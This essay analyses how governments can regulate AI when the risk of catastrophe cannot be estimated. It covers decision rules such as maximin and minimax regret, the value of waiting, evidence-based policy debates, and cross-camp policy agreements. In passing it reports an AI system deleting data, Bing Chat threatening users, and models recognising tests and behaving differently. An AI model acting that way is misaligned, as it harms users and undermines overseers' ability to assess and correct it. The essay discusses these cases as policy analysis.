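Scientists can use theory to estimate the risk from asteroids because asteroids obey well-understood physics. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out from them how often large ones happen. Data from nuclear tests help show how large an impact must be to raise enough dust to ruin harvests worldwide. No comparable theory exists for technological progress or for how governments will respond to it.

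A good forecasting record is also weak evidence that someone can estimate very small risks accurately. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and another who is just as good except that they never give a figure below 1%. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Yet if the two answered different questions, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably which was better using the logarithmic score, a common measure of accuracy. If they answered the same questions, roughly a hundred thousand would be enough, but few people make that many forecasts in a lifetime.

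Because no one can check the estimates, they vary widely. In a 2022 tournament whose participants spent months trying to persuade one another, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates for extinction by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Narayanan and Kapoor also see reasons for an upward bias. People who worry about AI are more likely to join the field or take up forecasting, and the logarithmic score imposes an infinite penalty on forecasters who give zero probability to an event that then happens. They don't examine the reasons for a downward bias because they think people who want to restrict others must bear the burden of proof.

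This burden follows from their view that the state should not limit people's freedom "based on controversial beliefs that reasonable ...". An official who stops a company from publishing its model owes the company a reason, and a forecaster's unexplained estimate of 10% isn't one. They would reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk of catastrophe. They favour policies that suit a wide range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible.

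### Tokson's reply

In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, the law professor Tokson (2024) objects that this premise would invalidate a great many existing laws. Governments have acted on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification with only rough estimates of the risks. He accepts that AI is more uncertain than any of these. But he thinks that if a technology carries a nontrivial risk of catastrophe, a government should choose the policy with the best worst-case outcome, a rule known as maximin. He considered SB 1047 a small step in the right direction.

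Tokson also thinks the estimates are better than Narayanan and Kapoor allow. He divides the danger into parts that each have some precedent. AI already beats people at chess and Go, which is relevant to whether it could surpass them generally. One system trained to sort data quickly learned to delete it all, which is relevant to whether AI will do what its makers want. Since humans came to dominate the planet, other species have died out at 100 to 1,000 times the earlier rate, which is relevant to what might happen to humans if AI became dominant. A forecaster can estimate the probability of each part and multiply the results.

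Multiplying the parts also multiplies the errors. If reasonable people estimate each of three parts at anywhere from 5% to 50%, their answers will range from 0.0125% to 12.5%, a thousandfold difference. Precedents help people think about the danger but don't bring them much closer to a number. Tokson also says that a majority of AI experts put the chance of extinction or something equivalent at 10% or more. The median expert in the tournament that Narayanan and Kapoor cite gave 3%, so the claim depends heavily on which experts are asked and how.

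Tokson's argument about the premise is stronger. The premise resembles the philosopher John Rawls's principle that citizens should justify state power to one another with reasons all could accept, and should rely on science only where it isn't controversial. But Rawls meant this for constitutional questions and basic justice. Applied to every safety rule, the premise would give a veto to whoever had the lowest reasonable estimate of the risk. It also exempts inaction from justification. If a government lets a company release a dangerous model, other people bear the risk because officials believed the release was safe, and reasonable people can reject that belief too.

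A reader made a similar point in the comments on the essay, asking how Narayanan and Kapoor know that restrictions are unnecessary and likely to increase the risk if nobody can estimate it. The reader welcomed policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but thought they should also help if the risk is high.

Another commenter objected to both sides that a legislator needs to know how much a policy would change the risk, which an overall probability of doom doesn't provide. It is also unclear what that probability would be without any effort at safety, because companies already try to make their systems controllable so they can sell them.

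*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, defends forecasting more modestly, arguing that probabilities let readers see who has been consistently right about AI progress. That is a good reason to publish them, since nobody can show that a vague claim like "AI could be very dangerous" was a bad forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree when the forecasts are about capabilities or economic effects. But a good record on those questions won't show whether to trust someone's estimate of the probability of extinction.

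Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody can currently prove that the risk is 10% rather than 0.1%. A policy that makes sense at only one of those figures will therefore look arbitrary to the people who lose out from it, but some policies make sense at both.

### Choosing without a probability

Suppose a government must choose among no rule, a conditional rule triggered by a dangerous capability, and strict licensing of all advanced models. In this example, AI will turn out to be either dangerous or not. The losses below are in invented units and include the harm from AI and the burden of the policy.

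| Policy | Cost if AI proves dangerous | Cost if it does not | Worst cost | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 100 | 0 | 100 | 80 |
| Conditional rule | 30 | 2 | 30 | 10 |
| Strict licensing | 20 | 15 | 20 | 15 |

A government that follows Tokson's maximin compares the worst possible loss under each policy and chooses licensing, because it can't lose more than 20 that way. This method is attractive when people can't agree on a probability, because it doesn't need one. But the government would make the same choice if the chance of danger were one in a billion, and would then almost certainly lose 15 for nothing. Tokson avoids this by reserving maximin for nontrivial risks, although deciding whether a risk is trivial requires a judgement about probability.

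Maximin also requires people to agree on what the worst case is. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that restrictions would increase the danger, licensing might result in a loss of 110 in the dangerous case. A government using maximin would then choose the conditional rule.

Another method is to compare policies by their regret, meaning how much more each one costs than the best policy would have cost in the same circumstances. If AI proves dangerous, licensing has the lowest cost, at 20, so the conditional rule has a regret of 10 and having no rule has a regret of 80. If AI proves harmless, having no rule is best, and the regrets are 2 for the conditional rule and 15 for licensing. In 1951 the statistician Leonard Savage proposed choosing the policy whose largest possible regret is smallest. A government following his proposal would choose the conditional rule, whose regret is at most 10.

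A weakness of this method is that adding a policy the government will reject can change which of the others it chooses. Suppose someone adds a complete ban to the list, costing 5 if AI is dangerous and 60 if it isn't. The ban's own largest regret is 60, so the government rejects it. But the best possible result in the dangerous case is now 5, which raises the conditional rule's largest regret to 25 while licensing's stays at 15, so the government switches to licensing. Someone who prefers licensing could therefore propose a ban just to bring about that switch.

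The usual method in economics is to minimise the expected cost, which does need a probability. If p is the chance that AI proves dangerous, the expected costs are:

No rule: 100p

Conditional rule: 30p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 28p

Strict licensing: 20p + 15(1 − p) = 15 + 5p

The conditional rule has a lower expected loss than no rule if p is above 2/72, or about 2.8%, and a lower expected loss than licensing if p is below 13/23, or about 56.5%. Legislators who disagree about the risk should vote differently only if their estimates fall on opposite sides of one of these thresholds. A legislator who puts the danger at 3% should therefore vote for the same policy as a colleague who puts it at 50%. Two legislators at 2% and 4% should vote differently, even though their estimates are close, because the 2.8% threshold lies between them.

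This lets a government justify acting without an agreed probability. It has to show only that the risk is between 2.8% and 56.5%, not that it is 10%. The result doesn't fully satisfy Narayanan and Kapoor, since the conditional rule does slightly more harm than good if the risk is negligible. But the net harm is small enough that a government could defend the rule to someone who thinks the danger is imaginary.

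### How much depends on the invented numbers?

If each policy has a fixed cost in each case, whatever those costs are, it is best over a single unbroken range of probabilities, though for some policies that range may be empty. The costs alone determine where one range ends and the next begins.

If the tests often miss the dangerous capability, the conditional rule might cost 80 in the dangerous case instead of 30. It would have the lowest expected cost only if the probability of that case were between about 9% and 18%, and minimising regret would favour licensing. If the rule cost more than about 89 in the dangerous case, it would never be the best choice. Someone who distrusts the tests can therefore reject the conditional rule without changing their view of the risk.

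Real disagreements can also be too wide to fit within the range. In the adversarial collaboration, the sceptics ended with a median of 0.12% for existential catastrophe and the concerned participants with 20%, on opposite sides of the 2.8% boundary. If the loss from the rule in the harmless case were 0.05 instead of 2, the lower boundary would fall to about 0.07% and both groups should support the rule. They might also agree more about the probability of a smaller disaster, such as a long blackout, though preventing it would be worth less.

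Extinction is hard to put in the table. Some people count the loss of everyone who might have lived in the future, which makes the harm practically infinite. Any policy that reduces the risk even slightly is then worth almost any sacrifice, and the lower boundary falls to zero. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal hell outweighs everything else. A finite figure avoids the problem, but people who disagree about extinction are unlikely to agree on one.

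The table also allows for only two outcomes. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) recommends robust decision making, in which analysts test each policy against hundreds of plausible futures and look for the conditions under which it fails, without having to say how likely each future is. But analysts still have to choose the futures, and a sceptic and a pessimist can disagree about which are plausible enough to include. They also can't test a policy against a consequence nobody has thought of. *AI under great uncertainty* (Nordström, 2021) argues that governments considering AI for public services face decisions of this kind, in which people haven't identified all the consequences or even all the options.

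Mengesha gives a practical reason not to leave these questions open. In experiments modelled on climate negotiations, players must jointly contribute enough money to avert a disaster. When they don't know how much is enough, cooperation collapses, even among players who want it to succeed, because each expects the others to hold back. Mengesha therefore proposes that AI companies, cloud providers and government agencies file plans for specified emergencies, so that none has to guess what the others would do.

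### When is it worth waiting?

The discussion so far has assumed that the government must choose once, but it can often wait and learn more. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed how the option to wait changes an irreversible decision. A government that leaves a forest standing this year can still cut it down next year, but if it cuts the forest down now, it can't use anything it later learns about the forest's value. The case for cutting therefore has to be stronger than a simple comparison of expected costs and benefits would suggest, even if the government isn't averse to risk.

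A developer that publishes a model's weights can't take them back, and advocates of restriction can use this to argue for delaying a release. Their opponents can argue that restrictions may be hard to reverse too. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that acting too early can entrench measures that don't work. The officials who enforce a bad law will probably defend it, and even if a legislature repeals it, the companies that left because of it may not return.

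Climate economists have had the same argument about when to act. Greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a very long time, which favours cutting emissions early, but money spent on an unnecessary wind farm can't be recovered. Charles Kolstad showed in the 1990s that these two kinds of irreversibility work against each other. Irreversibility therefore doesn't settle whether to act until someone compares how hard each mistake would be to undo, and a pandemic would be much harder to undo than an unnecessary licensing office.

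The table can show what waiting is worth. Suppose the chance that AI proves dangerous is 20%, so the conditional rule has an expected cost of 7.6. A government could instead do nothing for a year while researchers carry out a study that is certain to settle whether AI is dangerous. It would then adopt licensing, at a cost of 20, if AI proves dangerous, and pay nothing otherwise. The expected cost of this plan is 4, so waiting seems to save 3.6.

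However, the disaster might happen during that year and cost 100 instead of 20. If q is the chance of this, given that AI is dangerous, then:

expected cost of waiting = 0.2 × [100q + 20(1 − q)] = 4 + 16q

Waiting is better than adopting the conditional rule only if q is below 22.5%. A government should wait if it expects the dangerous models to be several years away, but not if it thinks they may already exist.

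The study also has to settle the question, which Anthropic's laboratory trial on biological weapons failed to do. If the government still puts the danger at 20% after a year, it has accepted the risk of waiting without learning anything. The government could also adopt the conditional rule now, continue the research and change the rule later, which is usually better if the rule imposes little burden and is easy to repeal.

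Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects waiting for conclusive evidence when the harm would be severe. But it postpones work on some risks until researchers know more about the capabilities involved, since the concerns may prove unfounded. The company expects to see these risks coming as long as safety research speeds up too. That condition is important because delay only helps if someone uses the time to learn more.

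### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues call the choice between acting too early and waiting too long the "evidence dilemma". The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the previous edition of their report, was starker about the danger of delay, warning that a sudden leap in capabilities could "make mitigation impossible".

The evidence is likely to come late for several reasons. AI systems improve from month to month, while major laws usually take years. Developers have commercial reasons to withhold what they know. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and behave differently, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release. A good test result would therefore be less reassuring than it looked, and a government waiting for a bad one might wait too long.

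The report makes no policy recommendations, which may be why people with such different views could work on it. Kapoor helped write it, and Narayanan was a senior adviser. Stephen Casper, who thinks a lack of evidence is often a reason to regulate, also helped write it.

Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as evidence. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom commissioned an expert report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which accepts prediction and modelling as evidence alongside observed harm. This choice matters a great deal for catastrophes because, as an article in the AI policy publication Transformer points out, the ideal is never to observe one. Someone who accepts only observed harm therefore rejects any rule to prevent the first catastrophe, however good the other evidence is.

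### Evidence as a reason to delay

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that industries have long used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. They quote a doctor who told Congress in 1965 that it should take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and the physicist Fred Singer, who wrote in 1990 that the science of global warming was "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". They place these quotes beside a line from the congressional letter against SB 1047 and ask the reader to guess who said what.

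It is an effective trick, but people can use similar words in very different situations. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had already concluded that smoking caused lung cancer, so the doctor was resisting existing evidence. Nobody has comparably strong evidence that AI will cause a catastrophe. The history shows that a demand for proof can be a delaying tactic, and that people who profit from delay are the most likely to use it that way. It doesn't show that Lofgren, who signed the letter, was trying to delay.

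Their argument about bias in the evidence is better. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause, so other developers couldn't learn from it. Researchers also tend to study what they can easily measure, and many have received money from the companies whose products they study. A good safety record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine flights before it exploded on the tenth, and the earlier successes had made engineers less attentive to the warnings. A government that waits for existing research to reveal a problem may therefore be relying on people who have little reason or opportunity to find it.

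Casper and colleagues conclude that the response to weak evidence should depend on the kind of rule. Substantive regulation limits what developers can do with their systems, and a lack of evidence can be a good reason to postpone it. Process regulation governs how developers work, for example by requiring them to test a model and record the results. A lack of evidence is a reason to adopt process regulation at once, because these rules produce the missing evidence.

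They propose 15 goals, none of which depends on a particular view of the risk. Governments would set up institutes to study AI and require developers to register their most advanced models. Eight more goals concern what developers must document:

- the model's intended uses and basic facts about it
- their own assessment of its risks
- an assessment by an independent examiner
- their plans for reducing the risks
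- what they learn by monitoring the model after release
- their security measures
- the computing power they use
- any procedure for shutting the model down

The public would get redacted versions of these documents, and courts could compare one company's documents with another's. Casper and colleagues reviewed six countries and the European Union in February 2025 and found that none let courts make such comparisons, although California's SB 1047 would have. The remaining goals are labels on AI-generated content, protection for whistleblowers and prompt reports of serious incidents.

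They call the downside of a duty to register models "practically negligible", since the worst that can happen is some unnecessary paperwork. That is probably true of registration, but less true of the whole list. An independent risk assessment costs real money, and they openly want courts to use the documents against careless companies. Lawyers currently advise companies not to write down the dangers they discover, because an opponent could produce the document in court. A legal duty to write them down would remove that option, and companies will spend more on documents that could lose them a lawsuit than on routine paperwork.

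Casper and colleagues accept that disclosure could lead to tougher rules, as Ball feared with SB 1047. They answer that legislators would be acting because the information had persuaded them, which is what evidence-based policy means. This is a good reply to anyone who has asked for more evidence, but it won't reassure people who expect officials to misread the documents or who think frank admissions of uncertainty will look like confessions.

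### The reply from advocates of evidence-based policy

Casper and colleagues aimed much of their criticism at *A Path for Science and Evidence based AI Policy* (2024), a statement by 17 researchers, including Narayanan. They complained that it hid five authors' industry ties and that its research milestones were too vague to be useful. The first complaint was fair, since readers should know when someone writing about regulation works for Meta.

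The statement was more moderate than its critics suggest. It proposed a high standard of evidence for "highly committal policy", which leaves room for less committal rules. It also called for greater transparency from developers and better monitoring of harm after release. In 2025 all 17 authors and three colleagues published a fuller version, this time listing their business interests. They acknowledged that tobacco and oil companies had exploited uncertainty, and wrote that policymakers should not remain idle while the evidence was poor.

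Their new recommendations overlap heavily with the 15 goals. Under them, governments would encourage testing before release, make large developers disclose their safety practices to the public, and collect reports of harm. Governments would also protect independent researchers, who may have to break a company's terms of service to find out whether a model's safeguards work. Where the evidence about AI is weak but the danger exists with or without AI, as in computer security, governments would strengthen society's defences first. Narayanan and Kapoor take a similar view in their later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, where they make reducing uncertainty a main goal of policy.

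The two groups therefore disagree less about evidence than the titles of their papers suggest. They still have to decide which rules are too great a commitment to adopt without strong evidence. For example, Casper and colleagues see a compulsory audit as a procedural requirement, but a small company that can't afford one may be unable to release its model.

The Transformer article suggests testing whether someone who asks for evidence is sincere by asking what evidence would change their mind. If they name a test result or an incident that would justify a rule, a government can look for it, but someone who refuses to name any may only want to avoid regulation. The 17 researchers partly pass this test, because they asked for a plan that matches possible discoveries to policies but left others to specify the discoveries.

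### What evidence do regulators receive?

American agencies generally have to invite public comments on a proposed rule and consider them before making it final. Companies that call for evidence-based policy can use these comments to supply evidence. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) examined 2,664 substantial comments on 40 AI-related proposals and requests for information from ten federal agencies. They used language models to extract the sources each comment cited.

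Businesses cited fewer sources than every other kind of commenter except private individuals. In comments of equal length, universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses, which mostly cited websites.

The study found little sign in the comments that companies were overwhelming regulators with technical material, which some critics of the industry had expected them to do. Businesses also did not cite themselves unusually often. More than half of all the commenters checked cited themselves at least once, and 38 of them, from several sectors, accounted for about 55% of the self-citations.

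Tran and colleagues think the low number of citations "conflicts deeply" with the industry's calls for evidence-based policy. The comparison is suggestive, but the business group includes every kind of company that commented, and the companies calling for evidence may not be the ones that cited little. Counting citations also can't show whether the sources were good, whether they supported the claims, or whether regulators took any notice. The study cites earlier work on 854 federal rules, which found that agencies often mention a comment without changing the rule.

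A count of citations also leaves out AI companies' unpublished data about their own models, which is the evidence they are best placed to provide. University researchers can't cite what Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment, for example. A regulator needs either the company's cooperation or a law requiring disclosure to see it.

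## What do people with opposed forecasts both support, and does their agreement last?

Some people want AI companies to disclose more about their models because they expect the disclosures to be alarming, while others who expect them to be reassuring want them just as much. In November 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who had co-written the *AI 2027* scenario, joined Narayanan and Kapoor, their opponents in the argument about AI's future, in publishing a list of measures they all supported.

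Their joint text, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, grew out of a two-day workshop in July 2025 at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Larsen, Kapoor and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini had tried to find strong disagreements about the next few years, and were surprised when they couldn't. Carlini then brought in the others and wrote a first draft from his conversations with them, which they revised until it represented their views.

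The joint text does not resolve the disagreement about the long run. Two months earlier, in a section of *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) had explained why it is hard to find a "middle ground" between the two positions.

### The shared forecasts

The two groups defined strong AGI as AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, including learning and working independently, but faster and more cheaply. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen gave median arrival dates of 2030, 2035 and 2033, all later than their April estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor didn't expect it soon, because they thought an AI would need long experience of the real world to become that capable. They accepted that if strong AGI arrived within ten years, their theory would have failed or stopped being useful.

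Until then, both groups expected AI to behave like a normal technology. Some of their forecasts have aged quickly.

| Shared forecast in November 2025 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| In early 2029, AI will still be unable to discover new science independently | Overtaken, at least in mathematics |
| Before strong AGI, AI will not work autonomously for long periods | Doubtful, since models finish software tasks that take a person about a week |
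| Before strong AGI, automating parts of AI research will not speed it up dramatically | Doubtful, since METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed |
| By 2027 or 2028, AI may beat experts on most existing benchmarks | On course |
| At the end of 2029, AI may still be unable to book a flight reliably | Not yet due |
| Strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029 | Not yet due |

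The forecast about new science failed within about a year, when models proved theorems that no human had proved. Its defenders could reply that people still chose many of the problems, or that mathematics is not a science, but few readers in 2025 would have read the forecast so narrowly. A narrower version still holds. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) report that expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the papers AI agents produced when they attempted open-ended AI research. They see a growing gap between tasks with checkable answers and tasks without them, and plan to repeat the test with better models.

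Most of the policy agreement doesn't depend on these forecasts. The two groups chose measures they thought sensible in any future, and an independent audit is no less useful if AI turns out to be better at mathematics than they expected. One exception is their view that wider use of AI in the economy is generally good. They argue that it brings immediate benefits, helps defenders and lets society learn about the technology's flaws. This argument is stronger if AI improves slowly enough for people to act on what they learn.

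Forecasts matter more to whether people think the measures are enough than to whether they support them. If the world in early 2029 will look basically like the world of 2025, a legislature can start with disclosure and decide later whether to do anything stronger. Someone who now expects AI research to accelerate before 2029 can support every measure on the list and still think the list is far too short.

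### The same measures for different reasons

In the joint text, the two groups give separate reasons for only some of the measures. The other reasons in this table follow from what each group has written about AI's future.

| Measure | Why the *AI 2027* group wants it | Why Narayanan and Kapoor want it |
|---|---|---|
| Research on alignment, and controls that work even if alignment fails | Alignment is essential, because other controls will fail as AI becomes superhuman | Alignment helps, but other controls can do much of the work |
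| No autonomous AI control of critical systems, such as nuclear weapons or data centres | Nobody can yet show that an AI deserves this much trust, though that may change | People should keep control and limit what each system can access |
| Transparency, independent audits, and protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers | Outsiders need to know how close companies are to automating AI research | Governments need evidence about risks that nobody can yet estimate |
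| Technical expertise in government | Officials must be able to recognise a sudden leap in capability | Officials must help hospitals, power companies and others to defend themselves |
| No secret acceleration of AI research | It could lead to an intelligence explosion that nobody outside the company can oversee | It will probably meet bottlenecks, but secrecy would hamper oversight anyway |

In 1995 the legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this kind of agreement "incompletely theorised", meaning that people accept a decision without agreeing on why it is right. For example, one person may want to protect an endangered species for its own sake and another because it might yield a medicine, but both can vote for the same law. Sunstein thought judges and legislators depend on such agreements, since they would rarely decide anything if they had to settle their deepest disputes first.

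This agreement may not survive a change in circumstances, because the law's supporters have no shared reason for backing it. If an AI system passed every safety test anyone could devise, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen might let it run a data centre, because they object to current systems but leave open the possibility of trusting later ones. Narayanan and Kapoor expect controlling AI to remain an important job for humans, so the two groups could then disagree about the law.

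Philippe Mongin, a philosopher and economist, raised the more serious worry that people may all prefer a policy because of beliefs that cannot all be true. He called this spurious unanimity. It matters because economists usually treat unanimous preference for a policy as a strong point in its favour.

Suppose Ruth and Daniel, the officials who disagree about the risk from a new model, both support an outside audit of frontier models. Ruth expects the auditors to find something alarming, which would lead to strict licensing. Daniel expects a clean result that would end the demand for licensing. Each counts getting their way on licensing as a gain of 10 and losing as a loss of 10, and the audit costs each of them 1. If p is the probability that the auditors find something alarming, their expected gains are:

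Ruth: 10p − 10(1 − p) − 1 = 20p − 11

Daniel: 10(1 − p) − 10p − 1 = 9 − 20p

Ruth puts p at 80% and Daniel puts it at 20%, so each expects a gain of 5 and votes for the audit. But Ruth gains only if p is above 55%, and Daniel only if it is below 45%. If they came to agree on p, at least one would want to withdraw their vote.

The agreement becomes sound if the audit also has a benefit that both officials value regardless of what it finds. If the audit helps software companies fix flaws, and each official values this at 15, Ruth's expected gain becomes 20p + 4 and Daniel's becomes 24 − 20p. Both gains are positive for every possible value of p.

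The joint text could conceal a disagreement like Ruth and Daniel's. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen may expect disclosures to show that AI research is accelerating and that governments must intervene, while Narayanan and Kapoor may expect them to show bottlenecks that make such intervention unnecessary. But both groups want to know who is right, and said they were working together on ways to measure this. Narayanan and Kapoor also acknowledged that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this would be more likely if AI began to improve itself. I think the two groups' agreement on audits and whistleblower protection is genuine, because these measures also help with ordinary safety problems. Agreement would be less secure among legislators who supported disclosure only because they were sure what it would show.

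### Twenty options for five futures

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, looked for robust policies without bringing opponents together. For CFG's *AI Preparedness*, its researchers tested policy options for Europe against five scenarios they had developed in workshops with experts:

- **Plateau.** AI keeps improving, but with diminishing returns, and open-weight models spread.
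- **Big AI.** A few companies dominate, and others can't afford to catch up.
- **Arms Race.** The United States and China compete, and safety suffers.
- **Diplomacy.** An incident or strong evidence of danger leads governments to negotiate.
- **Takeoff.** AI automates its own development and improves very quickly.

Evaluators rated more than forty options for urgency, political tractability, difficulty and performance across the scenarios. They also recorded how confident they were in recommending each option and chose their own top ten. CFG kept the twenty that did well in every scenario, giving extra weight to confidence and top-ten votes. If three or more evaluators saw serious downsides in particular scenarios, CFG flagged the option as potentially controversial.

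CFG's proposals include hiring AI experts into government at close to industry pay, using AI to defend critical infrastructure, making open models harder to misuse, and funding basic safety research. CFG also proposes a "CERN for AI", modelled on the European physics laboratory, and equipment for verifying international agreements. The overlap with the joint text is clearest on government expertise and safety research.

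Other options have much less to do with AI. CFG's first recommendation is to unify Europe's capital markets, so that start-ups can raise money across 27 countries under one set of rules. CFG rates this critical in Big AI and Arms Race, essential in Takeoff, important in Diplomacy and valuable in Plateau. European reformers already wanted it for other reasons, which helps explain why the proposal rates well in every scenario. CFG rates its political tractability as low.

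The method is limited because the scores are judgements about imagined futures, and CFG drew many of the options from its own earlier research. CFG also judged the options by whether they strengthen Europe's strategic position, not by whether they reduce the danger from AI. Building more computing capacity, for example, might help Europe in all five scenarios, but someone who wants to slow AI down would be unlikely to call it robust.

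CFG warns against adopting only some of the twenty options, because one of them, a European AI laboratory, would need the computing capacity that another provides. This warning fits poorly with a method that scored each option separately. A government might well adopt only six, and CFG believes that could leave Europe with fragments that can't compete.

Testing for robustness can also exclude the most valuable policy. Suppose one measure is worth 2 in every scenario, while another is worth −1 in four scenarios and 50 in Takeoff. If the five scenarios are equally likely, the second measure is worth 9.2 on average, more than four times the first. An evaluator who wants a measure that works in every scenario would still reject it. CFG gave robust and tractable measures priority over ones that suit a single scenario, so its list is a poor guide to what Europe should do if Europe becomes confident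 that Takeoff has begun.

A robust measure can still favour one country. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, an American list on automated AI research, calls for better verification and resilience, but also for extending the American lead over China. A European who wants the EU to be a neutral broker between the two countries might regret that last measure a great deal.

### Has agreement led to laws?

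People have tried to form coalitions like this before. In *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground*, Arnold and Toner (2024) addressed a feud between "doomers", who feared an AI catastrophe, and "ethicists", who worried more about surveillance, discrimination and working conditions. Ethicists called talk of catastrophe hype, and many doomers considered present harms trivial by comparison. Arnold and Toner argued that the quarrel was helping technology lobbyists, since both groups wanted regulation.

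Their proposed agenda, which each side could support for its own reasons, is much like the 2025 list. The agenda included expertise in government, better ways to measure AI's capabilities and risks, independent audits, and public tracking of incidents. They suggested that federal agencies buy some AI systems only if an outside auditor had certified them, and that a public body supervise the auditors, as one already does in accounting. They also wanted clear rules on liability, which the joint text leaves out.

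Two very different pairs of opponents arrived at much the same measures, which is encouraging. But the measures may also be what remains after each side has removed everything it can't accept.

So far these coalitions have had little success in Congress. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that even the measures both sides supported, such as transparency, audits and protection for safety researchers, had led to no concrete federal action. A group of representatives had urged the government to coordinate better on cyber risks, but only in a letter. Kapoor and Narayanan blamed a government that gives people too many chances to block a policy, which suggests that settling disputes among experts would remove only one obstacle.

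Legislators have since made some progress. In July, a Republican and a Democrat were among the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, which would require audits, incident reports and risk assessments from the largest developers (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). By mid-September, House committees had approved eleven AI bills, including one with similar requirements (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). None had reached the House floor.

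The White House can move faster than Congress. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, Executive Order 14409 significantly changes the federal approach to frontier AI. One fellow's project would strengthen that approach with independent assessment, which both sides of the joint text would welcome.

### Do weak measures lead to stronger ones?

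Nearly everything the two sides agree on is mild by the standards of people who fear extinction. One writer who wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence until somebody can prove it safe still supports milder laws. If companies have to publish safety tests and can't punish whistleblowers, the public is more likely to hear about alarming behaviour in time to demand something stronger. A government that wants to halt dangerous training later will also need to know who is doing it.

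The same writer sees risks in this approach. Legislators may feel that they have already dealt with AI, and campaigners have less time for stronger proposals. A company that must follow its published safety plan may publish a vaguer one. These risks are small when no stronger bill is available, since an organisation can endorse a mild bill in an afternoon.

It is unclear from history whether passing a weak law makes a strong one more likely. Weak laws have sometimes preceded strong ones and sometimes not, and when they did, growing public concern could explain both. Psychologists have studied a similar effect in individuals, called the "foot in the door", in which people who grant a small request become more willing to grant a larger one. A 1983 review by Beaman and colleagues found mixed results, including some in which people became less willing. The effect might also not carry over to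 legislatures, which are very different from a person answering a request.

In California, by contrast, the demand for a stronger law may have made a weaker one easier to pass. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and a year later signed the milder SB 53, which includes some of the agreed transparency measures. Nobody can show, however, that SB 53 would have failed without the demand for a stronger law.

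Starting with transparency and adding binding rules later is riskier if AI improves quickly. *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up*, an essay on the news site Transformer, criticises Anthropic's chief executive for proposing this order. It argues that if the dangers are as close as Amodei thinks, his plan is a gamble that Congress will act promptly once it has more evidence. This objection is strong against Amodei and anyone else who expects very powerful AI within a few years, but much weaker against Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect there to be time. Contributors to the joint text can therefore agree on the first law and disagree about when to begin work on the second.

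A weak federal law can also replace stronger state laws directly. In June 2026, a bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act proposed twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. In exchange, it would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours, although Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) names one of them, Lori Trahan, as its co-author. A safety group also criticized the draft for doing too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

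Someone who supports audits could reasonably oppose a bill like this, because the audits, even if better than nothing, might be worse than the state laws they would displace and any that states would have passed during the freeze. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) made this comparison for a leaked bill that Anthropic had drafted, which resembled the FRONTIER Act but had some tougher provisions and some milder ones. He had supported SB 1047, but he didn't think the draft was clearly better than passing nothing, because it would override so much state law.

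A mild measure is a good first step if it produces information that could justify a stronger one and leaves legislators free to act on that information. An audit requirement that also prevents states from responding to the audits meets the first condition but not the second.

### Safety researchers and accelerationists sign together

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic went public, the Center for AI Safety published a statement against the company that drew an unusually wide range of supporters. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI first while warning that such AI could escape human control, of weakening its safety pledges, and of lobbying for "self-serving regulation". It concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and that people must reject its attempt to amass power. By 24 November it had more than 1,000 signatories, according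 to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*.

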